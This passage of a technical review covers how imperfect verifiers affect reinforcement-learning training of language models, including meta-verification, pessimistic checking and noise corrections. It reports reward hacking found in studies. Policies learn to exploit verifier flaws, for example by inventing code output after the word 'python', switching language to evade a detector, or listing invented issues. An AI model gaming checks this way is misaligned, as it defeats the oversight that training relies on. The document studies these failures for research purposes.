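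In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.5 reduces each error that expert referees found to one sentence naming the specific defect, then decides whether the verifier found the same defect. It is told to treat the referees' list as complete, so if the verifier reported a real error that the referees missed, that error would count as invented.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its verifier's criticisms

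Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to report real errors (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a model write and refine solutions. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

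The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues, and gives its own score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the reward for the score is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

The training multiplies this by a format reward, which is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Neither factor depends on the issues listed, so a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if every issue it lists is made up.

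Shao and colleagues' solution is *meta-verification*, a check on the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It judges whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade becomes a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

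The table shows how this changes the reward, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its instructions correctly.

| Expert's score | Verifier's score | Issues reported | Reward before | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all real | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | some real, some invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | all invented | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

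Meta-verification doesn't penalise missed errors. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must treat an analysis that reports no issues as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score reward discourages the verifier from overlooking them.

This makes rejection riskier for the verifier. Suppose that a proof is either correct or fatally flawed, that the verifier gives it a probability $c$ of being correct, and that the verifier would name the real flaw with probability $h$ if there is one. Accepting the proof earns $c$ on average and rejecting it earns $(1-c)h$, so rejection pays only when

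$$c < \frac{h}{1+h}.$$

If the verifier always finds the real flaw, the threshold is 1/2, the same as without meta-verification. If it finds the flaw half the time, the threshold falls to 1/3. The extra factor should therefore make rejections rarer and more accurate. Shao and colleagues report that the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before, but they don't report rejection recall and false rejections separately, so we can't tell whether rejections changed in this way.

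The average quality of the verifier's analyses reportedly rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training. However, the meta-verifier graded these analyses, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from that same model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning which errors the meta-verifier misses. Experts would need to grade the analyses again to measure the real gain.

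### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The team then used the verifier to train a proof generator. When the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Checking the proof in a separate call may not fix this. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research-level proofs, reports that when the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, it often missed subtle flaws in its own work.

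DeepSeek's remedy was to reward the self-assessment. The generator writes a proof $Y$ and then an analysis $Z$ that ends with its own score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $R_Y = s$ and also grades the analysis, and the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\bigl(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\bigr), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the generator gets no reward for claiming that the proof is correct, but gets 0.24 for scoring it 0 and naming the real flaw. If the proof is correct, the generator gets 1 for recognising that and 0.76 if it wrongly scores the proof 0.

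In this formula $s$ is the verifier's score, so the generator learns to predict that score, even when it is wrong. The reward also gives the generator no incentive to express degrees of confidence. Suppose the verifier has a 70 percent chance of scoring a proof 1 and a 30 percent chance of scoring it 0. Ignoring the grade for the analysis, a self-assessment of 1 earns an average score reward of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a self-assessment of 0.5. With a squared penalty, as in the Brier score, the self-assessment of 0.5 would earn 0.75, and the self-assessment of 1 would still earn 0.7. Under DeepSeek's rule, the generator maximizes this reward by answering 1 whether the chance of a score of 1 is 55 percent or 99 percent.

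The finished system does produce something like a confidence score. For hard problems, it writes many proofs, checks each one 64 times, and revises the best until one passes every check or 16 rounds are over. Experts judged that it fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three contests held in 2024 and 2025, and the proofs of those 20 had passed all 64 checks. The paper does not report how often proofs that passed only 50 or 60 checks were correct, or whether any flawed proof passed all 64. Even if none did, 20 confident acceptances without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of about 15 percent.

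### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of each proof. For each analysis that reports issues, the system runs $m$ meta-verifications and keeps the analysis if most confirm the issues. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are kept, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis reports a confirmed issue, the label is 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

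This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The team checked the procedure's labels and found that they agreed well with expert judgement, but did not report a figure for the agreement.

The procedure requires much stronger evidence for a low label than for a 1, since it assigns a low label only when several criticisms are confirmed and a 1 whenever none are. If each of 16 analyses had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a subtle flaw, all 16 would miss it 44 percent of the time, and the flawed proof would enter the training data labeled as correct.

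### Frontier models against expert annotations

DeepSeek's figures cover only its own verifier. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a broader test on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The test includes only proofs that looked plausible and that received conflicting verdicts when a model judged them repeatedly, so they are harder to judge than typical proofs.

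Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and marked the first fatal error, along with any repairable errors before it. In one example, a proof is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but the fatal error is that it never shows a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also mixes up a sign convention, which is easy to repair. A verifier that objects only to the sign is right to reject the proof but has missed the fatal error.

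Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each verifier's output with the experts' notes. It gives 1 point for a full match, 0.75 for finding the main error but missing others or adding minor false ones, 0.5 for a correct rejection with a reason that poorly matches the notes, and 0 for a wrong verdict. Its grades matched human experts' grades 96.7 percent of the time.

The table gives the results for seven of the eleven entries. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs, so it is low if either score is low. The last column is not in the paper. It assumes that 47 percent of the proofs were invalid, as the published error counts imply, and counts verdicts regardless of the reasons given for them.

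| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons | Implied rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 65.1 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 64.9 | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 63.3 | 77% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3 | 62.0 | 74% |
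| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 | 58.5 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 55.2 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51.0 | 90% |

The ranking by balanced F1 is nearly the reverse of the ranking by rejection accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 comes last of the seven on balanced F1 because it accepted most of the invalid proofs, but about nine in ten of its rejections were correct, compared with about three in four of GPT-5.5's.

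Across all eleven entries, the average score on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points when the reasons for rejection also counted. This drop understates how often the reasons were poor, because a correct rejection with a poor reason still earns half credit. GPT-5.5 lost 18.2 points. The share of its correct rejections with a poorly matched reason could range from almost none, if all the losses came from partial matches, to half, if they all came from poorly matched reasons. The published figures don't show where in that range the share falls. Claude lost only 2.9 points, so at most about 15 percent of its correct rejections had a poorly matched reason.

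Some of the proofs labeled "invalid" may have only minor errors. The scoring rules count a proof as incorrect if it has any marked error, even a repairable one, so a verifier loses points for reasonably accepting a proof whose only flaw is a slip in notation.

When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it rarely made up an error outright. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of its 95 mistaken rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, the model accepted only 53 percent of the valid proofs.

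*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on a set of 21 proofs. The standard verifiers consistently rejected some valid proofs over gaps that did not exist or over standard conventions. The paper's own system, which confirms each flaw before rejecting a proof, made no arbitrary rejections but still failed to approve three valid proofs. One of these proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The system correctly objected that the problem's stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, while the human expert had assumed, as is usual in that field, that they were positive.

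Rewarding a verifier for good reasons may also improve its verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier twice, once with rewards for the verdict alone and once with rewards for the reasons too. On 94 held-out proofs, the version rewarded for reasons rejected 72.1 percent of the invalid ones and the other version rejected 67.3 percent, while both accepted about the same number of valid ones. Because the test set is small, the difference in rejections is only two or three proofs.

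The benchmark collects verdicts without probabilities. Each model judged every proof four times, which would have allowed a rough confidence score, but the published results average the four runs. They also don't separate a model's verdicts on its own proofs from those on other models' proofs.

### Rejecting a proof if any check fails

Since verifiers miss so many errors, one response is to check each proof several times and reject it if even one of the checks finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this *pessimistic verification* in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*.

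Suppose that a single check rejects a flawed proof with probability $r$ and a correct one with probability $f$, and that repeated checks are independent. After $n$ checks, the rejection recall and the false rejection rate are

$$1-(1-r)^n \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $f = 0.05$, and half of all proofs flawed, this gives:

| Checks | Rejection recall | False rejection rate | Rejection accuracy |
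|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 82% |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | 74% |

Rejection recall triples, but rejections become less accurate because each extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a correct proof. A majority vote has the opposite effect. It accepts a flawed proof whenever most checks miss the flaw, so with three checks recall would fall to 22 percent. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference in practice.

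They tested three versions. The simple version checks the whole proof several times. The vertical version splits the proof into chunks and checks each one closely. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. In one comparison using GPT-5-mini, a single check had a balanced F1 of 0.78. The simple version with twelve checks raised this to 0.87 at twelve times the cost, and the progressive version reached 0.85 at 2.4 times the cost.

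Real checks are far from independent. Kong and colleagues also used pessimistic verification, with eight checks by their trained verifier. A single check accepted 81.4 percent of valid proofs and rejected 77.0 percent of invalid ones. Eight independent checks at those rates would accept only 19 percent of valid proofs and reject practically every invalid one. The actual eight checks accepted 79.4 percent and rejected 85.0 percent. A verifier tends to make the same mistake each time it reads a proof, so eight checks achieved little more than one or two independent ones would have. This limits how many valid proofs are wrongly rejected, but more checks won't find the errors that the verifier consistently overlooks.

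Huang and colleagues reviewed rejections of olympiad proofs that human graders had given full marks. They argue that many of these apparently false rejections were correct because the proofs contained errors the graders had missed.

| Verifier | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 13 |

If the review is right, nearly half of GPT-5's "false" rejections were correct, while most of the smaller Qwen model's were baseless. But the samples are small, and the researchers were reviewing cases that counted against their own method. GPT-5 with progressive verification labeled one of their three test sets, so that set can't provide independent evidence that the method works. Kong and colleagues attributed almost all of GPT-5.5's false rejections to excessive strictness, but they report no category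 for annotator mistakes.

The researchers also put pessimistic checks into a loop in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and revised proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The total score was 13 out of 42 with no checking, 17 with twelve simple checks and 22 with progressive checks. On one problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking. These are single runs, so the drop may be due to chance, but on another set of problems the loop turned some correct solutions into wrong ones.

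Pessimistic verification discards information about confidence. A proof that fails one of twelve checks gets the same verdict as a proof that fails all twelve, although the second rejection is probably much more reliable. Accuracy by number of failed checks would show where to set a threshold for confident rejections, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

### Learning from a copy that sees the solution

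DeepSeek's method needs experts to grade the verifier's criticisms. Wu and Raghunathan's *self-trained verification*, published in May 2026, uses reference solutions instead. A model that can't find the flaw in an attempt on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

The method uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher $V^\star$ sees the problem $x$, the attempt $y$ and the reference solution $y^\star$, while the student $V_\theta$ sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training brings its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The loss is

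$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[D\bigl(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)\,\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x,y,y^\star)\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ rewards verdicts that match the answer key. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the method on problems with a final answer, not on proofs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote solutions and revised them for up to 20 rounds using the verifier's feedback. On hard mathematics problems, 27.4 percent of its final answers were correct with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with the untrained one. On problems the model never solved unaided, the trained verifier raised accuracy to 5.5 percent. The abstract's claim that accuracy on hard mathematics roughly doubles can therefore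 apply only to these problems. On the hardest science questions, accuracy rose from 2.1 to 21.0 percent.

Training the verifier on verdicts alone and using a version of DeepSeek's meta-verification each helped only slightly. The second used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so it was not a full test of the method.

A further experiment tested whether accurate criticism helps even when every verdict is correct. The researchers replaced each verdict with the true one and varied only the feedback. The untrained model's feedback raised accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 percentage points compared with a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2.

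The trained verifier still gives bad reasons. In one of the paper's own examples of better feedback, it rejects a solution because the solution calculates an elapsed time of 140 hours, then works out the correct time as 140 hours. The solution's final answer was wrong, so this counts as a correct rejection.

The paper describes the trained verifier as better calibrated, but it measures the share of accepted solutions that are correct as the verifier accepts more of them. At the same acceptance rate, that share was three to five times higher for the trained verifier than for the untrained one. The paper does not report ECE or the accuracy of rejections, and experts did not check how many of the reported errors were real.

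## How wrong verdicts change what a model learns

How much a mistaken verdict changes the model depends on how the training method turns verdicts into updates. The usual method for reasoning models is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), and nearly all the experiments below use it or a close variant.

### One group of eight

GRPO samples several solutions to the same problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The method then compares each solution with its group by calculating an *advantage*,

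$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a Countdown puzzle with target 19, and three are correct. The verifier wrongly rejects (7 × 3) − 2, wrongly accepts 5 × 3 + 7 − 2, and judges the other six correctly. So three rewards are 1 and five are 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

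| Solutions | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 2 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Correct, rejected | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Wrong, accepted | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Wrong, rejected | 4 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

Training pushes the policy away from the correct solution (7 × 3) − 2 and towards the wrong one that equals 20. It pushes the policy in the right direction on the other six solutions. The average advantage is 0.60 for correct solutions and −0.36 for wrong ones, so training still favours correct solutions, but the gap is 0.96 instead of the 2.07 it would be if every verdict were right.

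A single wrong verdict matters more in a group whose solutions all deserve the same verdict. If all eight solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, that solution gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. As the policy improves, all-correct groups become more common and a fixed verifier's rejections become less accurate.

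### Errors that depend only on the truth

Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate and $f$ the false rejection rate, and assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid y_i] = a + (1 - a - f)\,y_i.$$

A wrong solution earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-f$. If $\bar{y}$ is the share of the group that is correct, the group's mean reward is $a + (1-a-f)\,\bar{y}$ on average. Subtracting it cancels the first term:

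$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar{r}] = J\,(y_i - \bar{y}), \qquad J = 1 - a - f.$$

Such errors therefore multiply the learning signal by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the group of eight, $a$ is 1/5 and $f$ is 1/3, so $J$ is 0.47, the ratio of 0.96 to 2.07.

$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often. It equals rejection recall minus the false rejection rate, so a verifier that rarely rejects has a low $J$ however accurate its rejections are. In Kong and colleagues' test on proofs, Claude Opus 4.8's rejections were more accurate than GPT-5.5's, but its $J$ was lower (0.34 versus 0.52). For GPT-4's verdicts on graph colourings, $J$ was about −0.02.

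Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. In their simplest model, a share $p$ of the policy's solutions to a problem is wrong, and with small training steps that share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong solutions die out. If it is zero, accuracy drifts at random, and if it is below zero, wrong solutions take over. The last factors make learning slow when nearly all solutions are right or nearly all are wrong, and a policy that never solves a problem cannot learn to solve it.

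The standard deviation complicates this because GRPO divides by the spread of the verdicts, errors included. If the verifier accepts a share $q = a + J(1-p)$ of all solutions, then $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, while error-free rewards would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Relative to error-free training, the signal is therefore

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The table gives this ratio for two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.5. One accepts half of all wrong solutions, the other rejects half of all correct ones, and neither makes any other mistakes.

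| Share of solutions wrong | Signal with false acceptances only | Signal with false rejections only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

False acceptances slow learning more than false rejections do while the policy is weak, and the reverse is true once the policy is strong. The formula assumes large groups, and the difference is smaller in groups of eight.

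### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the role of $J$ by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. Unit tests judged each program, and the researchers flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run.

| $J$ | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
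|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0, adding false rejections and lowering $J$ further.

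At a $J$ of 0.3, the run with only false acceptances did worse. The formula for the signal predicts this for a policy that starts out wrong 87 percent of the time. The paper instead connects the result to its theory of late training, but in that theory errors die out faster when there are no false rejections, which would favour the run that did worse.

The "rate" in the paper's title refers to the claim that, as long as $J$ is positive, errors only slow learning and noisy training eventually catches up. The experiment doesn't test this, because it ended while the noisy runs were still behind, and the paper leaves their long-run accuracy open. *Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi, concludes from 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning but lower final accuracy in two common situations: when the training budget is fixed, and when training penalizes moving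 away from the starting model (a *KL penalty*), as many systems do for stability. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller $J$ moves that point closer to the starting model, so longer training may not close the gap.

Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. In one study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, close to the 75.9 percent it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent of rewards flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

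### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A verifier's mistakes are usually *systematic*, meaning that they follow some feature of the solution, such as its format or a familiar misconception. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared systematic errors with random ones on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact program checked the answers, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and track true accuracy throughout. The table shows the share of new problems solved at the first attempt after training.

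| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
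| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm in most runs because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered them. This was true even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But if the verifier rejects all answers in some subject, the policy can't avoid the rejections and gets no useful signal there.

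The two keywords led to different outcomes because they changed the model's solutions in different ways. With "Certainly", the model started its solutions with that word but otherwise reasoned mostly as before. Soon the verifier accepted nearly everything, the advantages shrank to zero, and learning stopped early. With "python", the model wrote code that it could not run, made up the output, and gave that as its answer. Training rewarded this habit until the model had lost nearly all its ability to do the sums.

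The theory based on $J$ fails to predict the "python" result. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so $J$ is 1 minus the false acceptance rate and can't fall below zero. The theory therefore predicts that, at worst, the model stops improving, but the model collapsed. The prediction failed because the theory treats all wrong solutions alike, while this verifier favoured one kind.

To predict which features are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated a feature's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that solutions with the feature would get from an error-free verifier. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any solution containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs are the paper's illustrations:

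| Phrase | Share of solutions at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear in correct solutions caused a plateau, while common phrases that tend to appear in wrong solutions caused a collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions and never gave an answer. Rarer phrases that tend to appear in wrong solutions, such as "let me verify", usually faded before the model came to rely on them.

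The initial error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high but not slightly too low (or the reverse) made fewer false acceptances at the start than one that accepted both, but the policy ended up less accurate. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model trained normally with the "python" verifier because it never wrote the word.

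Using an exact verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the keyword and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Injected keywords are artificial, and real errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with real unit tests that were too weak to catch some wrong programs. In three model families, these false acceptances did not become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, the false acceptances inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, so the average hid the damage on those tasks.

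### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

A model that judges its own work is likely to accept the mistakes it tends to make. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested a similar situation without a self-verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. An earlier study had built this key and found that training on it did little harm. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, removed them, and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems.

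After training with an answer key that was entirely wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training with the correct key, and about 10 points lower on AIME problems. Rewarding it just for putting an answer in the required format worked at least as well as using the wrong key. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10 percent of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was.

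During training, the average reward was 149 percent higher with the wrong key than with the correct one, because the wrong key contained answers the model already tended to give. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the worse run was going better. The model's outputs also became less varied. After training, it solved slightly more problems than before when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given several. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

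On these problems, the key rejects every correct solution and accepts some wrong ones, so $J$ is negative. The theory predicts that the model will eventually stop producing correct solutions to the training problems. It doesn't cover new problems, where the model's accuracy on a single attempt still improved slightly, possibly because of the reward for using the required format.

A self-verifier could be better or worse than this key. It may accept both the correct answer and the familiar wrong one, as Davidson and colleagues' models did with old and new facts, in which case $J$ need not be negative. But a fixed key accepts only one answer per problem, while a policy can search for any output that a model acting as judge will accept. The section on self-play covers this danger.

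### Correcting for estimated error rates

If errors depend only on the truth and their rates are known, a formula can remove the bias from the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to do it. Their *backward correction* replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - f}.$$

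With $a = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$, the reward is 1.29 for an acceptance and −0.14 for a rejection. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, as it would be with a perfect verifier.

Applying this correction before GRPO's usual calculation would have no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it exactly. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normal advantages. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that this kind of correction is exact for a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. It is approximate for standard GRPO, because the method has to estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

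Random errors multiply the expected signal by $J$ and the correction divides by $J$, so it effectively changes the learning rate, as Egashira and colleagues point out. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, and when $J$ is small, the division also magnifies chance variation.

Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* avoids dividing by $J$ and needs only the false rejection rate, $f$. It gives accepted solutions a weight of $f$ and rejected ones a weight of $f - 1$. With the same error rates, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct solution's weight averages zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8), and a wrong one's averages −0.7, which is $-J$. On average, the method penalizes only wrong solutions, which makes it similar to learning from rejections alone, the approach in the next section.

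Cai and colleagues estimate $f$ during training using *appeals*. A simple program compares each answer with the answer key, and a small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the program accepts 500 solutions and rejects 500, and the small model overturns 10 of 50 sampled rejections. That suggests about 100 of the 500 rejections were false, so $f$ is about 100/600, or 17 percent. The calculation assumes that the program never accepts a wrong answer and that the small model is right whenever it overturns a rejection.

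The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Program's verdicts | Language model as judge | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

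The full method beat the program's uncorrected verdicts by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Overturning rejections without the correction made three of the four models worse, perhaps because some of the overturned rejections were right. Training directly on the language model's verdicts was worse still and left Llama less accurate than before training.

Cai and colleagues also violated their assumption by making the false rejection rate depend on the answer's format, at 5 percent for some formats and 45 percent for others. Accuracy was 31.9 percent with the forward correction and 17.6 percent without it, which is below the untrained model's 20.3 percent. $J$ was positive for every format, so something other than a weaker signal must have lowered the uncorrected run's accuracy. The corrected runs also replaced GRPO's normal advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the correction.

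Zhu and Kang replaced half of the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. The forward correction did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even when given the true error rates. A wrong key entry causes the same error every time the policy gives that answer, and changing the weight of all acceptances can't undo that. A self-verifier has this problem too, and it can't easily estimate its own error rates by re-examining its rejections, because it may repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false acceptances that the policy can learn to exploit.

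### Measuring errors on the policy's own solutions

Gupta and Joshi mainly conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. This explains some apparent contradictions between studies. Studies that found an imperfect verifier good enough mostly flipped verdicts at random, while the errors in Zhu and Kang's study matched what the model already believed. Their survey's evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results came from a single run or one pairing of policy and judge.

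A verifier's error rates probably also change as the policy improves. In one study covered by the survey, a verifier working without reference answers had a rejection recall of 0.68 on a weak model's solutions and 0.17 on a strong model's, so its $J$ on the strong model's solutions was at most 0.17. The same verifier wrongly rejected 49 percent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, so the survey treats the same drift during training as likely but mostly unproven.

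Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates, or $J$ with a confidence interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A test at the start would have missed the "python" error almost entirely, since the keyword was rare until training rewarded it. They also recommend plotting an oracle's reward next to the training reward, which would have exposed the problem in Zhu and Kang's run. Finally, they recommend breaking results down by problem, since averages can hide damage to particular tasks.

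These measurements need fewer oracle checks than estimating the accuracy of confident rejections. If the oracle finds 200 correct and 200 wrong solutions in a random sample, and the verifier rejects 10 percent of the correct ones and accepts 20 percent of the wrong ones, $J$ is 0.70 ± 0.07. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 0.5 by the end of training. But $J$ counts a rejection at a probability of 0.45 the same as one at 0.01, so it can't show whether training on only the most confident rejections would be safer.

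## Olympiad problems: rejections that are accurate but rare

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often the rejections were right, then trained models on rejections alone. This appears to be the most direct published measurement of rejection accuracy in a model that checks its own work.

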